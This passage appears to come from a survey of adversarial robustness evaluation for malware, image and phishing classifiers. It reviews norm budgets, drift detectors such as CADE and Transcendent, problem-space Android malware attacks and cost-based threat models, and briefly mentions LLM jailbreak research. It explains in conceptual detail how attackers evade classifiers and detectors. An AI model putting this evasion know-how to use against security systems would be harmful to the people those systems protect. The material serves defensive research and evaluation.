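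Very low error on ordinary data doesn't make a classifier safe either. Gilmer and others had earlier found, using an artificial dataset, that a strong adversary could reliably find errors in a model that misclassified fewer than one input in 100 million. The adversary used a directed search, since random inputs would almost never have produced an error.

### Lines across handwritten digits

Madry and colleagues trained a defended network to read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection. Gilmer and colleagues broke the defence by altering background pixels. They also asked what would happen if the same kind of defence protected a filter for prohibited images.

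Someone attacking such a filter would have to keep the content recognizable but could change everything else. Gilmer and colleagues turned this into a rule for digits. They counted any pixel brighter than 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, as part of the pen stroke. The attack could not change pixels within two steps of the stroke, counted horizontally and vertically, but could change any others. The network misclassified every image attacked this way.

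A larger norm budget would not have solved the problem. The altered images were so far from the originals that a budget large enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits, so label propagation would no longer work.

A second, cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and checked whether the network's output changed. The attacker didn't need to know the network's design, weights or training data, and the median number of queries before an error was six.

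*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which Goodfellow also co-wrote, would not count either result as a break of the defence, because it requires attackers to stay within the limits that the defender has stated. It still describes showing a weakness outside those limits as "important and useful research", because the system may be of limited use in practice. The two positions are compatible. Madry's network did what its designers had claimed for changes of up to 0.3, but the claim did not cover attackers who can draw on the background.

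These experiments used images, so they don't measure how often malware classifiers fail in this way. But the reasoning also applies to programs, where the payload corresponds to the pen stroke and an attacker can rewrite or pad the rest.

### Which unusual samples count

If the attacker's goal determines what belongs in the test, a sample doesn't need to resemble the training data to be included. Barreno and colleagues explain why attackers are likely to use samples that don't. Many learning methods assume stationarity, which means that the data a classifier sees in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Low training error suggests good performance in use only under that assumption, and an attacker who controls some of the inputs can easily violate it. Barreno and colleagues call coping with such violations the crux of secure learning.

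Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after examining deployed systems with millions of users. They argue that robust accuracy misses some of what attackers can do, because attackers can find out-of-distribution inputs that the designer never imagined. As an example, they cite an experiment in which researchers projected fake road signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around a road, causing a car under driver assistance to stop or swerve. Developers can often fix such a failure by retraining on the new examples, but attackers then look for others.

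A working piece of malware should therefore count in an evaluation even if nothing like it appears in the training data. This includes the malware with three added components in the six-feature example, which a filter for improbable samples would have discarded. A vector that no working malware can have does not count as an attack, however close it is to a real sample. Gilmer and colleagues write mostly about images and don't state this second conclusion, but it follows from their definition because an attacker has to be able to supply the input. Such vectors could still be useful for training a classifier.

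Attackers do have a reason to make their samples look ordinary if the system flags anything unusual. Avoiding the flag is then part of their goal, so the evaluation should include the detector that raises it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that how well such a detector works depends on whether attackers adapt to the defender's model. If they choose a method without regard to the model, their samples follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect examples and learn to recognize them. There is no fixed distribution to learn when the method adapts to the model. Many proposed detectors of adversarial images did well against existing attacks, but Carlini and Wagner defeated many of them by taking the detector into account.

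### Can anyone measure this?

The main objection is that a tester cannot, in practice, search everything that might serve the attacker's goal. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness must specify some limit on the attacker. Otherwise the claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits could corrupt the network's weights. They agree with Gilmer and colleagues that limiting the attacker to small changes may not be appropriate for malware.

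They still defend norm budgets as a useful exercise, because they think a model that fails under a small norm budget will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. This is plausible for images, because someone can display any altered picture, but less convincing for malware. In the Android competition, DeepTrust did badly against edited vectors but held up well against edited apps, although the attackers who edited apps also knew less about it.

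Shortly after the critique appeared, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without a norm budget, which Goodfellow and Carlini both helped to design. Defenders would submit a model that classified pictures as birds or bicycles and could decline to answer when its confidence was low. Attackers, with full access to the model, could submit any picture that was unmistakably a bird or a bicycle. A single confident mistake would defeat the defence, and the first model to go 90 days without one would win a large prize.

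Dropping the budget meant more labelling work, because a picture that was not made from a labelled example has no existing label. Human judges would have to examine every entry and agree unanimously. The organizers also planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that made small pixel changes and one that moved and rotated the image. The contest's public page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists an entry from December 2019 that scored 100% on all three. It gives no results for the unrestricted stage, which it still describes as in preparation.

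Other organizers ran a contest without a norm bound. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) argues that real attackers need not keep their changes small. The contest accepted large, visible changes if people still saw the same thing in the image. Its stated aim was to find more effective attacks, which is easier than showing that a defence withstands all of them.

The objection has since returned in research on large language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field has become harder to assess since it moved from small image changes to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its safeguards should block. Almost any text might work as a jailbreak, so researchers have no agreed set of attacks for comparing defences. Automated search works poorly in such a large space, and the strongest attacks often come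 from people. It is also hard to tell whether an attack succeeded, because someone has to judge whether the output is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, though it at least allowed numerical comparisons.

Success is easier to judge for malware. An attack succeeds if the classifier passes the file and the program then does what the attacker intended, and a tester can check both without debating what counts as harm. But the number of possible programs is unlimited, so a tester who finds no evasion may just not have tried the right ones.

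Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They propose tying each threat model (the assumptions about what attackers want, know and can do) to a real system, and ideally to attacks already carried out on it. Their example is a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built to handle the deliberate misspellings spammers were using at the time. The filter still made mistakes in the worst case, but it dealt with a common problem. For spam, malware and other cases where the attacker has a lot of freedom, Gilmer and colleagues recommend solving specific threats first and generalizing later.

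A real system also has limits that an abstract problem lacks, such as the number of attempts an attacker gets. It may have defences outside the classifier too. A voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, and a phone can check the depth and heat of a face as well as its picture.

For measurement, they suggest defining several families of changes that preserve the content, leaving some out of training, and testing on the ones left out. This gives an error rate on a known set of inputs without searching for a worst case, a search that had misled many earlier evaluations. They call the method more reliable but still limited, since random changes tend to affect models less than changes designed to fool them. A good result would show that the classifier copes with some unfamiliar edits, but a clever attacker might find others that fool it.

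If a test is tied to a real system, its result may not apply to another system or to next year's attackers. Evtimov and colleagues criticize benchmarks in general for fixing what the attacker can do, and recommend asking how much an attack would cost and what the attacker stands to gain. Fixing a list of edits, as Gimenez and colleagues do, is one way to keep the test well defined without limiting the size of the change.

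Rando and colleagues accept loosely defined attacks as evidence about real-world security when the potential harm is clear and immediate, so they aren't asking everyone to go back to norm budgets. For scientific work, they want formal, bounded problems, and they want researchers to state which of the two purposes each paper serves. Gilmer and colleagues made much the same request in 2018, when they suggested presenting research on small changes as a contribution to machine learning instead of security.

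## The case for discounting samples that look unlike normal data

Some systems pair the classifier with a drift detector, a tool that compares incoming files with the training data and flags unfamiliar ones. The operator can then disregard the classifier's label for a flagged file, ask an analyst to examine it, or use it for retraining. If the classifier mislabels altered malware that looks very different from the training data, the detector may still catch it. On this view, an evaluation that counts every sample the classifier mislabels overstates the danger.

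Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, build this into their definition of success. An attack has to get the malware labelled harmless and also keep it off the list of files that analysts will inspect. The share of attacks that succeed is therefore

P(fools the classifier) × P(not flagged, given that it fools the classifier)

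If the classifier misses 80% of the altered malware and the detector flags three quarters of those misses, 20% of the altered malware gets through. Testers can't use the detector's record on ordinary files to work out what share of the misses it will flag, because the changes that fool the classifier also affect how unusual a file looks.

The discount applies only to systems that have a drift detector. If a tester discards improbable samples when evaluating a product without one, the product gets credit for a defence it lacks. The argument also differs from Pierazzi and colleagues' requirement that an altered program look plausible to a person who inspects it, because a drift detector measures only statistical resemblance to normal data.

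### Steering an attack towards ordinary files

The PDF study by Biggio and colleagues gives a reason to expect that many evading samples look abnormal. Their attack lowers a score, *g*(*x*), that estimates which class is more likely for a given vector but not how common such vectors are. Lowering it can therefore lead the search into a region with almost no data, where scores are close to accidental because the training set provides little evidence.

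Biggio and colleagues saw this as a problem for the attacker. Someone who cannot access the real classifier has to build a copy, and the two may disagree in places where neither had any data. They therefore added a term that rewards similarity to known harmless files:

minimize *g*(*x*) − *λD*(*x*) subject to *d*(*x*, *x0*) ≤ *dmax*

Here *D*(*x*) estimates how densely harmless files surround *x*. Each known harmless file *xi* contributes exp(−*d*(*x*, *xi*)/*h*), and *D*(*x*) is the average of these contributions. In the PDF experiments, *d* was the total difference in keyword counts and *h* was 10. A harmless file with the same counts as *x* contributes 1, one that differs by 10 keywords contributes about 0.37, and one that differs by 50 contributes less than 0.01. The weight *λ* determines how much density matters relative to the score, and *λ* = 0 gives the original attack.

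In a demonstration with handwritten digits, an attack altered a 3 to make a classifier mistake it for a 7. Without the density term, the search soon found an image that the classifier labeled a 7, though it only faintly resembled one. With the term, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

On PDF files, the term made linear classifiers harder to evade with a given number of changes. The quickest way to lower the score did not lead toward the harmless files, so the search took a less direct path. Without the term, the attack raised the count of one keyword to the permitted maximum, then moved on to the next. A file made this way would probably look strange to any check for unusual files. Against non-linear models, the term helped the attacker, and it allowed the search to evade neural networks where it had stalled without it.

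Biggio and colleagues also suggested that defenders could make a classifier enclose the harmless class tightly, so that it no longer labels regions with few samples harmless. Attackers would then have to imitate legitimate files, which may not always be possible for a file that must carry a working exploit. Biggio and colleagues expected this approach to cause more false alarms. A drift detector serves the same purpose but is separate from the classifier.

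### How a drift detector scores a file

*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents a drift detector of the same name. Distances between raw feature vectors are not very informative when there are thousands of features and most are zero. CADE therefore trains an encoder, a neural network that compresses each vector into a much shorter one, called its embedding. In one Android experiment, the encoder reduced 1,340 features to 7. The training aims to let a second network reconstruct the original vector from the embedding, and to place files of the same class close together and files of different classes further apart.

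CADE then scores a new file as follows:

1. Average the embeddings of each class's training files to find the centre of the class.
2. Measure how far each of those files lies from the centre, and take the median distance, *m*.
3. Take the median of the absolute differences between those distances and *m*, and multiply it by a constant. The result, *s*, reflects how spread out the class is.
4. Measure the new file's distance *d* from the centre of each class, and compute |*d* − *m*|/*s* for each.
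5. Keep the lowest of these scores, and flag the file if it exceeds 3.5.

Because CADE keeps the lowest score, it flags only files that look unusual for every class. Suppose the harmless class has *m* = 1.0 and *s* = 0.4, and the malicious class has *m* = 1.5 and *s* = 0.5. A file at a distance of 2.6 from the harmless centre and 4.0 from the malicious one scores 4 for the harmless class and 5 for the malicious class. CADE keeps the 4 and flags the file. If the attacker moves the file to a distance of 2.2 from the harmless centre, the score falls to 3 and CADE does not flag it, although the file is still more than twice as far from that centre as a typical harmless file.

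Analysts have limited time, so CADE also ranks the flagged files by their distance from the nearest centre. An operator can replace the threshold with a review budget, under which analysts inspect only the *k* most unusual files. Whether they see a particular file then depends on what else arrives, so a batch of unfamiliar but legitimate software could push a piece of malware out of the top *k*.

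Yang, Guo and colleagues tested CADE on Windows malware from a security company. After training on 10 malware families, it detected 153 of the 160 new families in the test, and 96% of the files it flagged belonged to new families. But every file was malware, so the test didn't measure how many legitimate files CADE would flag. The researchers left attacks on CADE itself to future work.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

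Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked CADE and another detector, Transcendent, each paired with a neural network that classified malware. Their attacker knew a tenth of the training data and used it to build substitute models. The attacker then computed a single change that could be added to the feature vector of any malware and that could raise features but not lower them. Analysts could inspect 500 files from one month, and the study assumes that they would recognize any malware among them.

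| | Windows programs (Bodmas) | Android apps (Androzoo) |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2,381 | 16,978 |
| Features the attacker could choose from | 17 | 200 or 1,000 |
| Files in the month under review | 6,212 | 4,103 |
| Share of those files that analysts could inspect | 8% | 12% |
| Malware that fooled the classifier, smallest changes | 78–79% | 71–72% |
| Malware that fooled the classifier, largest changes | 96–100% | 95–99% |

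In the last two rows, which exclude the drift detector, larger changes fool the classifier more often, as usual. With CADE in place, enlarging an already large change could reduce the attacker's overall success. Large feature values formed patterns that were absent from the encoder's training data, so the encoder placed the altered malware far from the harmless centre. The classifier labelled these samples harmless, but CADE ranked them among the 500 most unusual files.

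Something similar happened on the Android data when the attacker changed 100 features instead of 50, still choosing from the same 200. The extra changes did more to make the apps look unfamiliar than to make them look harmless. Success could rise again when the attacker had 1,000 features to choose from.

To measure unfamiliarity, Transcendent instead draws a boundary between harmless and malicious files inside a network's internal representation, and treats files far from the boundary as typical of the class on their side. For each class, it computes a *p*-value, the share of that class's training files that are at least as unusual as the new file. It multiplies the *p*-value of the predicted class by one minus the highest *p*-value of any other class. If a file predicted to be harmless has a *p*-value of 0.6 for the harmless class and 0.1 for the malicious class, the result is 0.6 × (1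 − 0.1) = 0.54. Analysts inspect the files with the lowest results.

An attack that pushes malware deep into the harmless side may leave it far from every known harmless file, but Transcendent can still rate the file as typical because it is far from the boundary. Large changes that CADE would flag could therefore get past Transcendent, even when both used the same kind of encoder. On the Windows data, attackers did much better still when Transcendent used the malware classifier's internal representation, which is not explicitly trained to push the two classes far apart.

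A sample can thus be abnormal by one detector's measure and normal by another's, so a tester who wants to discount abnormal samples has to say which measure the deployed system uses.

Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it. The attacker optimized each change against either a substitute classifier or a substitute encoder, never both at once, so a stronger attack might succeed more often. But the attacker changed feature vectors, using simple rules to approximate the limits on real edits, so some of the successes may not correspond to working malware.

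Other monitors look for drift in whole batches of files. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, compared the scores that a classifier gave to Windows malware before and after feature-space attacks. One of their measures was the population stability index, which divides the scores into ranges and adds up

(*c* − *r*) × ln(*c*/*r*)

over all of them, where *r* is the share of unaltered malware in a range and *c* the share of altered malware. With just two ranges, a move from 90% of the malware in the upper range to 60% gives an index of about 0.54.

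When Acharya and Zhang raised the cap on the change to each feature from 0.005 to 0.1, in standardized units, the attack's success rate rose from 3.10% to 72.04% and the average index rose from 0.103 to 0.511. At the larger cap, adding a penalty for differing from the original malware lowered the index to 0.378 but also lowered the success rate to 52.73%. In this experiment, both the smaller cap and the penalty made samples less conspicuous but also less likely to evade the classifier.

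But part of that link is automatic, because the index measures changes in the classifier's scores and an attack can't succeed without changing them. Acharya and Zhang also compared a batch of only altered malware with a batch of only unaltered malware. In real traffic, a few attacks among many harmless files would shift the overall distribution much less.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

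Once a detector is in place, an attacker can treat it as one more function to evade. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed how much difference this makes for images by testing ten published detection methods against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker didn't know that a detector existed, the second knew how the defender trained it but had neither the finished detector nor the exact training data, and the third knew everything about it.

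One of the ten methods uses the density idea of Biggio and colleagues for defense. It estimates how densely training images of the predicted class surround a new image in the network's last hidden layer, and rejects images in sparse regions. On handwritten digits, it caught attacks by someone who didn't know about it. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, it failed even against that attacker, because 80% of the time the adversarial image had a higher estimated density than the original. Evading samples therefore don't always lie in regions that a detector estimates to be sparse.

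For the digits, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density to their attack, aiming for images in denser regions than half of the training data. The attack then fooled both the classifier and the detector at once, but it needed larger changes. The average L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, a size at which people begin to notice the changes. Attackers who had only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, succeeded with changes of the same size.

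None of the ten methods withstood a fully informed attacker. The most resistant one ran the network several times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the predictions disagreed. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, but people still could not see the changes.

Carlini and Wagner traced another detector's apparent statistical signature of adversarial images to the borders of the digit images, where natural pixels are almost always zero and adversarial ones usually were not. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border pixels unchanged. A drift detector for malware could likewise be reacting to a quirk in how someone collected the training files, which an informed attacker might easily reproduce.

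These results don't transfer directly to malware. An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image, while a malware author has to evade both the classifier and the detector and keep the program working. There may be no edit that does all three. But malware authors can usually make larger changes.

In experiments by Yang, Lie and Papernot, changes aimed at the centre of the harmless class stayed more effective against CADE as they grew than changes aimed only at the classifier. Against Transcendent with the same type of encoder, large changes worked better when aimed only at the classifier. These results are some evidence that knowing about the detector helps an attacker, but only if the attacker knows which detector it is.

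Attackers may also be able to interfere with what a detector learns. In *Learn to Adapt*, Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) injected adversarial samples into the data used by several drift detectors for network traffic and web addresses. The accuracy of the existing detectors, including CADE on the network data, fell steeply. Their own detector, designed to resist such samples, lost much less accuracy, though they tested it only against attacks they chose themselves.

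A drift detector can be worth having even if informed attackers can beat it. It may force them to make more changes, learn more about the system, or accept a lower success rate. But a test with attackers who don't know about the detector will overestimate how many samples it stops.

### Ten thousand alerts a day

A flag helps only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 harmless files a day and 100 attacks that fool the classifier. Its drift detector flags 1% of the harmless files and 90% of the attacks. If somebody acted on every flag, the detector would cut the attackers' success rate from 100% to 10%.

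The analysts, however, now have 10,090 alerts, of which 10,000 are false alarms and 90 (about 0.9%) are attacks. If they have time to inspect 500 and choose them at random, they will find four or five attacks on average, and about 95 of the 100 attacks will get through. If the detector ranks all 90 flagged attacks near the top, the same 500 inspections will catch them all. The detector's value thus depends heavily on its ranking, and an attacker who knows about the ranking needs only to stay below the top 500 to avoid inspection.

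Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many adversarial samples a detector catches when it flags 1% of natural ones. This makes detectors easier to compare, but 1% is far too many false alarms for a service that receives about a million harmless files a day. If the detector catches 90 attacks a day, it can flag at most 90 harmless files, or 0.009%, for at least half of its alerts to be attacks.

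Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that labelling 0.01% of a stream of more than a million web samples a day would take analysts eight hours. That is roughly 100 samples, so 10,090 alerts would take about a hundred times as much work. For malware, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) note in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* that neither manual expert analysis nor running each program in a sandbox scales to the volume of new samples.

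Yang, Lie and Papernot let analysts inspect 8% or 12% of all files, which would mean at least 80,000 inspections a day at the imaginary service. With 500 inspections, the service could cover only 0.05% of its files. Many of the samples that CADE flagged in the study might go uninspected under that limit.

The operator could block every flagged file without review. This would stop the 90 attacks, but it would also block 10,000 legitimate files a day. Some organizations might accept that on a few sensitive machines, but a public email service probably could not.

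### Testing the whole pipeline

Before discounting a working sample because it looks abnormal, a tester should show that the deployed system would have stopped it. The tester should run the sample through both the classifier and the drift detector, using the operator's actual thresholds and review capacity. The attacker in the test should know about the detector and try to evade both at once. The test also needs a realistic volume of harmless files, since they determine how far down the review list an attack ends up.

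The timing of the review also matters. In the study by Yang, Lie and Papernot, analysts picked their 500 files from all those that arrived over a month. If a user can open a file before it is reviewed, an analyst who identifies it three weeks later helps with retraining but does not prevent the attack. A tester should count that sample as a success for the attacker, however strange its features look.

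## Does distance in feature space measure an attacker's work?

Testing whether the number of changed features reflects an attacker's effort requires modifying real programs and comparing the work with the distance. Pierazzi and colleagues did this with Android malware, after working out the constraints a modified program must satisfy.

### Four constraints and no norm

Let *z* be a program and *T* a sequence of edits, so that *T*(*z*) is the modified program. Pierazzi and colleagues require four things of it:

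- The attacker can carry out every edit in *T* (available transformations). Someone attacking an image classifier can set any pixel to any whole number from 0 to 255, while a malware author may have tools that only add code.
- The program still does what the attacker needs (preserved semantics). The tester chooses a set of automated tests, and *z* and *T*(*z*) must give the same result on each.
- A person who looks at the program finds nothing odd about it (plausibility). In one study of disguised source code, software developers judged whether a human seemed to have written it.
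- Automatic clean-up before classification leaves the program unchanged (robustness to preprocessing). A defender might compress images, filter noise out of recordings or remove unused code from programs.

The preprocessing constraint rules out some attacks that appear successful. After attacking two PDF detectors, Xu, Qi and Evans found that classification depended heavily on whether a file contained font objects, which has little to do with whether it is malicious. A defender can easily remove such a feature, and Pierazzi and colleagues expect developers to remove brittle features like this first when they improve a model.

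None of the four constraints limits how far the feature vector moves. Pierazzi and colleagues used these constraints to describe eleven attacks, including their own. A cap on the size of the change appears only in attacks on images, faces, audio and text, where it helps keep people from noticing the change or misreading the content. None of the seven attacks on programs and documents has one.

Pierazzi and colleagues write Γ for the four constraints together and Ω for the limits Γ places on the feature vector. Γ can be stricter than Ω. For example, an attacker may want to keep a program about as large as ordinary ones, but if no feature records program size, Ω can't include that condition.

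### Changes that the attacker did not plan

Suppose an attacker wants to add *δ* to the feature vector *x*. The edit often needs further changes to keep the program valid, and Pierazzi and colleagues call the features that these alter side-effect features, *η*. If *φ* is the feature map, the modified program has the vector

*φ*(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + *δ* + *η*

The six-feature classifier from earlier illustrates the effect. Suppose a piece of malware has *m* but neither *p* nor any of the harmless components, so its score is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The attacker plans to add *g1* and *g2*, which should bring the score to −0.5. But if *g2* only works with the permission *p*, the edited program also has *p*, its score is 0.5, and the classifier flags it. If the attacker had planned to add three components, the score would have been −1.0 even with the extra permission.

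Side effects can also help the attacker, because they don't follow the gradient in either direction. The same component can have different side effects in different programs, and in general nobody can calculate them in advance. This uncertainty is one reason for an attacker to aim well past the threshold. Side effects can't improve a planned vector that already has the lowest score Ω allows, but they may move the score either way if the plan stops just past the threshold.

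They also break the link between distance and the number of edits. In the example, the attacker adds two components and three features change.

How much this matters depends on the kind of object. Pierazzi and colleagues list *η* as zero for the image, face, audio and text attacks they compare, roughly zero for the PDF attack, and nonzero for the attacks on JavaScript and Android apps. So the number of changed features probably indicates the number of edits better for PDF files than for apps.

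### What a feature-space attack implies about a real one

Let *f* be a score that is negative when the classifier labels a vector harmless, and read ⊨ as "satisfies". Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack on *z* exists only if

there is a *δ* ⊨ Ω with *f*(*x* + *δ*) < 0

This states the argument from inclusion formally, since the vector of any evasive program differs from *x* by a *δ* that satisfies Ω. It does not establish whether any program has a vector that differs from *x* by the *δ* a tester has found, or whether the attacker knows how to make such a program.

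A problem-space attack certainly exists if the condition above holds and, in addition,

for every *δ* ⊨ Ω there is a *T* with *T*(*z*) ⊨ Γ and *φ*(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + *δ*

This means the attacker can make every permitted change to the vector exactly, without side effects. If this holds for only some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those.

The additional condition requires control over every feature, but an attacker needs only one program that evades the classifier. We therefore learn very little about whether an attack exists when the condition fails. Neither condition measures effort either, since an evasive program may exist and take anywhere from a minute to a year to find.

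### Two Android detectors

For their experiment, Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 152,632 were harmless and 17,625 malicious. They counted an app as harmless if no antivirus engine on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it, and as malicious if at least four did. They excluded apps flagged by one to three engines.

They attacked the linear detector DREBIN and its hardened version SecSVM, which caps the weight of each feature. They ran each attack at two strengths. The weaker one stopped as soon as the detector labelled the app harmless, and the stronger one continued until the score was well inside the usual range for harmless apps.

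| | DREBIN | SecSVM |
|---|---|---|
| Test malware detected before any modification | 5,330 of 5,952 | 4,108 of 5,952 |
| Modifications that the software completed, weaker attack | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Modifications that the software completed, stronger attack | 85% | 73.3% |
| Completed modifications that evaded the detector | 100% | 100% |

Every app that the software managed to modify got past the target detector. Evading SecSVM took more feature changes, over 50 on average, but didn't make the apps look much stranger. Pierazzi and colleagues compared overall statistics of the modified apps with those of harmless ones. The attacks on SecSVM tended to raise these statistics, but the vast majority of modified apps stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of harmless apps, and the results for the two detectors differed little.

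That range is wide, so an app could be fairly unusual and still fall inside it. The researchers had also limited new permissions after early trials added too many, so the agreement on permissions results partly from that limit. Without such a limit, the other statistics still stayed reasonably close to those of harmless apps.

The attack was also quick. On a large server, working out which features to change took almost no time, and modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

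Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort with a norm overestimates how robust SecSVM is. Their results support this if effort means computing time or the risk of looking suspicious. The failed modifications fit that conclusion less well. With the weaker attack, 10.5% of the modifications failed for DREBIN and 19.6% for SecSVM, and the stronger attack had more failures against both. More feature changes were therefore associated with more failed attempts, which add to an attacker's work. Pierazzi and colleagues blame bugs in the research software they used and see no limit in principle, so a determined attacker might be able to fix most of the bugs.

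The 100% leaves out these failures. If we count each one as a failed attack, the success rate is between 73% and 90%.

SecSVM also missed 1,844 samples of unmodified malware, about three times as many as DREBIN's 622, partly because the researchers' training procedure for it worked less well. If we add the malware that evaded each detector through the weaker attack to the malware it missed unmodified, and assume that both detectors would have caught every app the software failed to modify, about 91% of the test malware gets past DREBIN and 86% gets past SecSVM. By this estimate, forcing the attacker to change more features helped the defender very little.

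Other features of the experiment favour one side or the other:

- The attacker had perfect knowledge of the training data, the features and the detector's weights. The time per app therefore excludes the work of learning about an unfamiliar detector, which may be the larger part.
- Pierazzi and colleagues split the apps at random into training and test sets instead of testing on newer apps. They wanted to make sure that the attack, and not the detector's age, caused the errors. A detector should do better on apps from the period it trained on, so they consider this the hardest case for the attacker.
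- They designed the modifications to leave the malicious behaviour alone, but only checked that each app would install and start in an emulator, a simulated phone. They call this a smoke test, and it can't confirm that the malware still did its harm.

The later journal version, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, describes a different dataset of 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018, but also finds that evading both the detector and its hardened version is feasible in practice. It reports an average time of a few minutes per app, compared with less than two minutes in the original. It also replaces robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts" in its list of constraints and adds experiments on adversarial training.

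### Putting a price on each feature

A tester who doesn't trust a norm can instead estimate how much work each change takes an attacker. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this for classifiers that combine many decision trees, a common type in security. Its main example is a classifier that detects spam links on Twitter using 25 features. Some describe the chain of redirects behind a link, such as how many countries it passes through, and others describe the account that posted it.

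For each feature, Chen and colleagues rate how much raising it would hurt the spammer and how much lowering it would, on a scale of negligible, low, medium and high. One consideration is money, since registering a new domain costs less than renting another server. Another is lost function, since a web page that secretly mines cryptocurrency can't easily drop the function that does the mining. A change may also attract attention, as when an account posts far more tweets than almost anyone else. The direction matters because a spammer can easily route a link through distant servers but may have no suitable servers close together.

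The attacker's total cost is then

Σ *wj* |*x′j* − *xj*|

where *xj* is the original value of feature *j*, *x′j* is the new value, and the weight *wj* depends on the feature and on the direction of the change. If every weight is 1, this is the L1 norm. In one of the four price lists that Chen and colleagues tried, the weights are 1 for negligible, 2 for low and 4 for medium, while changes with a high rating are impossible.

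The developer also uses the ratings in training, to set a range within which the attacker might move each feature. The range is wider for cheap changes than for expensive ones. When the algorithm builds a tree, it looks for splits that still separate spam from legitimate links after the worst changes the attacker could make within those ranges.

Chen and colleagues trained 19 classifiers this way, with different ranges. For comparison, they trained one in the ordinary way and three with a plain L-infinity cap, which lets every feature change by up to the same amount. They used an exact optimization method to find the evasion that takes the least work. The table shows the average work needed to evade some of these classifiers, under two sets of assumptions about how hard each feature is to change.

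| Training | Accuracy (%) | False positives (%) | Cost if high-rated changes are impossible | Cost if they have a weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38 | 0.89 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| L-infinity cap of 0.03 | 96.59 | 5.49 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| L-infinity cap of 0.05 | 94.51 | 7.27 | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| L-infinity cap of 0.1 | 91.89 | 11.96 | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| Priced, high-rated changes impossible, narrow ranges | 98.24 | 2.05 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
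| Priced, high-rated changes impossible, wider ranges | 96.54 | 4.09 | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| Priced, high-rated changes possible | 97.82 | 2.65 | 0.104 | 0.090 |

The best cost-aware classifier has an evasion cost of 0.106, which is 10.6 times that of the ordinary one but may still be small in absolute terms. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, so 0.106 is the cost of moving a single negligible-cost feature about a tenth of the way across its range.

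Chen and colleagues argue that prices work better than a norm, and the classifier in the last row does beat the one with a cap of 0.03 in every column. But the classifiers with caps of 0.05 and 0.1 cost more to evade than any of the 19 priced classifiers under all four price lists, though they wrongly flag 7% and 12% of legitimate links, respectively. Prices seem to have helped mainly by giving reasonable robustness with fewer false alarms.

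Even that is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues tried 19 classifiers trained to account for how hard each feature is to change, but only three trained with the same limit on every feature. They also trained the first group with a new algorithm of their own and the second with an older method. On four other datasets, the new algorithm had beaten the older one when both used the same limit on every feature, so some of the first group's advantage may come from the algorithm.

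### The cheapest way past a phishing detector

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) bases its measure of an attacker's work on time. Its dataset contains 11,055 websites, including 4,898 phishing sites, which imitate trusted ones to steal passwords or other details. Each site has 30 features, each with a value of −1 if typical of phishing, 1 if typical of legitimate sites, or 0 if neutral.

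A score of 1 means the phisher can make the change within a day, and a score of 4 means it takes several weeks. Earlier research found that the median phishing campaign lasts less than 21 hours and that 95% end within three days, so most phishers can't wait weeks for a change.

| Type of feature | Examples | Price of one step (−1 to 0, or 0 to 1) | Price of going from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Where the page's links point, its security certificate | 1 | 2 |
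| Semi-domain | How long the domain is registered for | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, amount of traffic | 4 | 8 |

The minimal evasion cost of a phishing site with vector *x* is the total price of the cheapest set of changes that makes the classifier *f* label it legitimate:

MEC(*x*) = min {*C*(*x* → *x′*) : *f*(*x′*) = legitimate}

Here *C* is the sum of the weights assigned to the changes between *x* and *x′*. Allagan and colleagues only let the attacker increase feature values, which corresponds to removing suspicious signs. Their search tries sets of changes in increasing order of *C*, so the first evasion it finds has the lowest *C*. The search stops when *C* reaches 18.

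They trained four kinds of classifier, from a simple linear one to large ensembles of trees, with accuracies of 92.7% to 96.5% on unmodified sites. On 300 phishing sites that all four detected, the median cost of evasion was 2 for every classifier. Depending on the classifier, the cost was above 2 for 22% to 28% of the sites and above 4 for only 2% or 3%. The more complex models were more accurate but hardly raised the cost of evasion.

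The evasions that took the least work also mostly changed the same few features. For each classifier, three features accounted for 82% to 96% of all the changes. For one of the tree ensembles, these were where the page's links lead, its certificate, and where its forms send what visitors type.

Allagan and colleagues explain the common median with what they call a cost floor. If a fraction *α* of the detected sites can get through with one change at the lowest price, *cmin*, then

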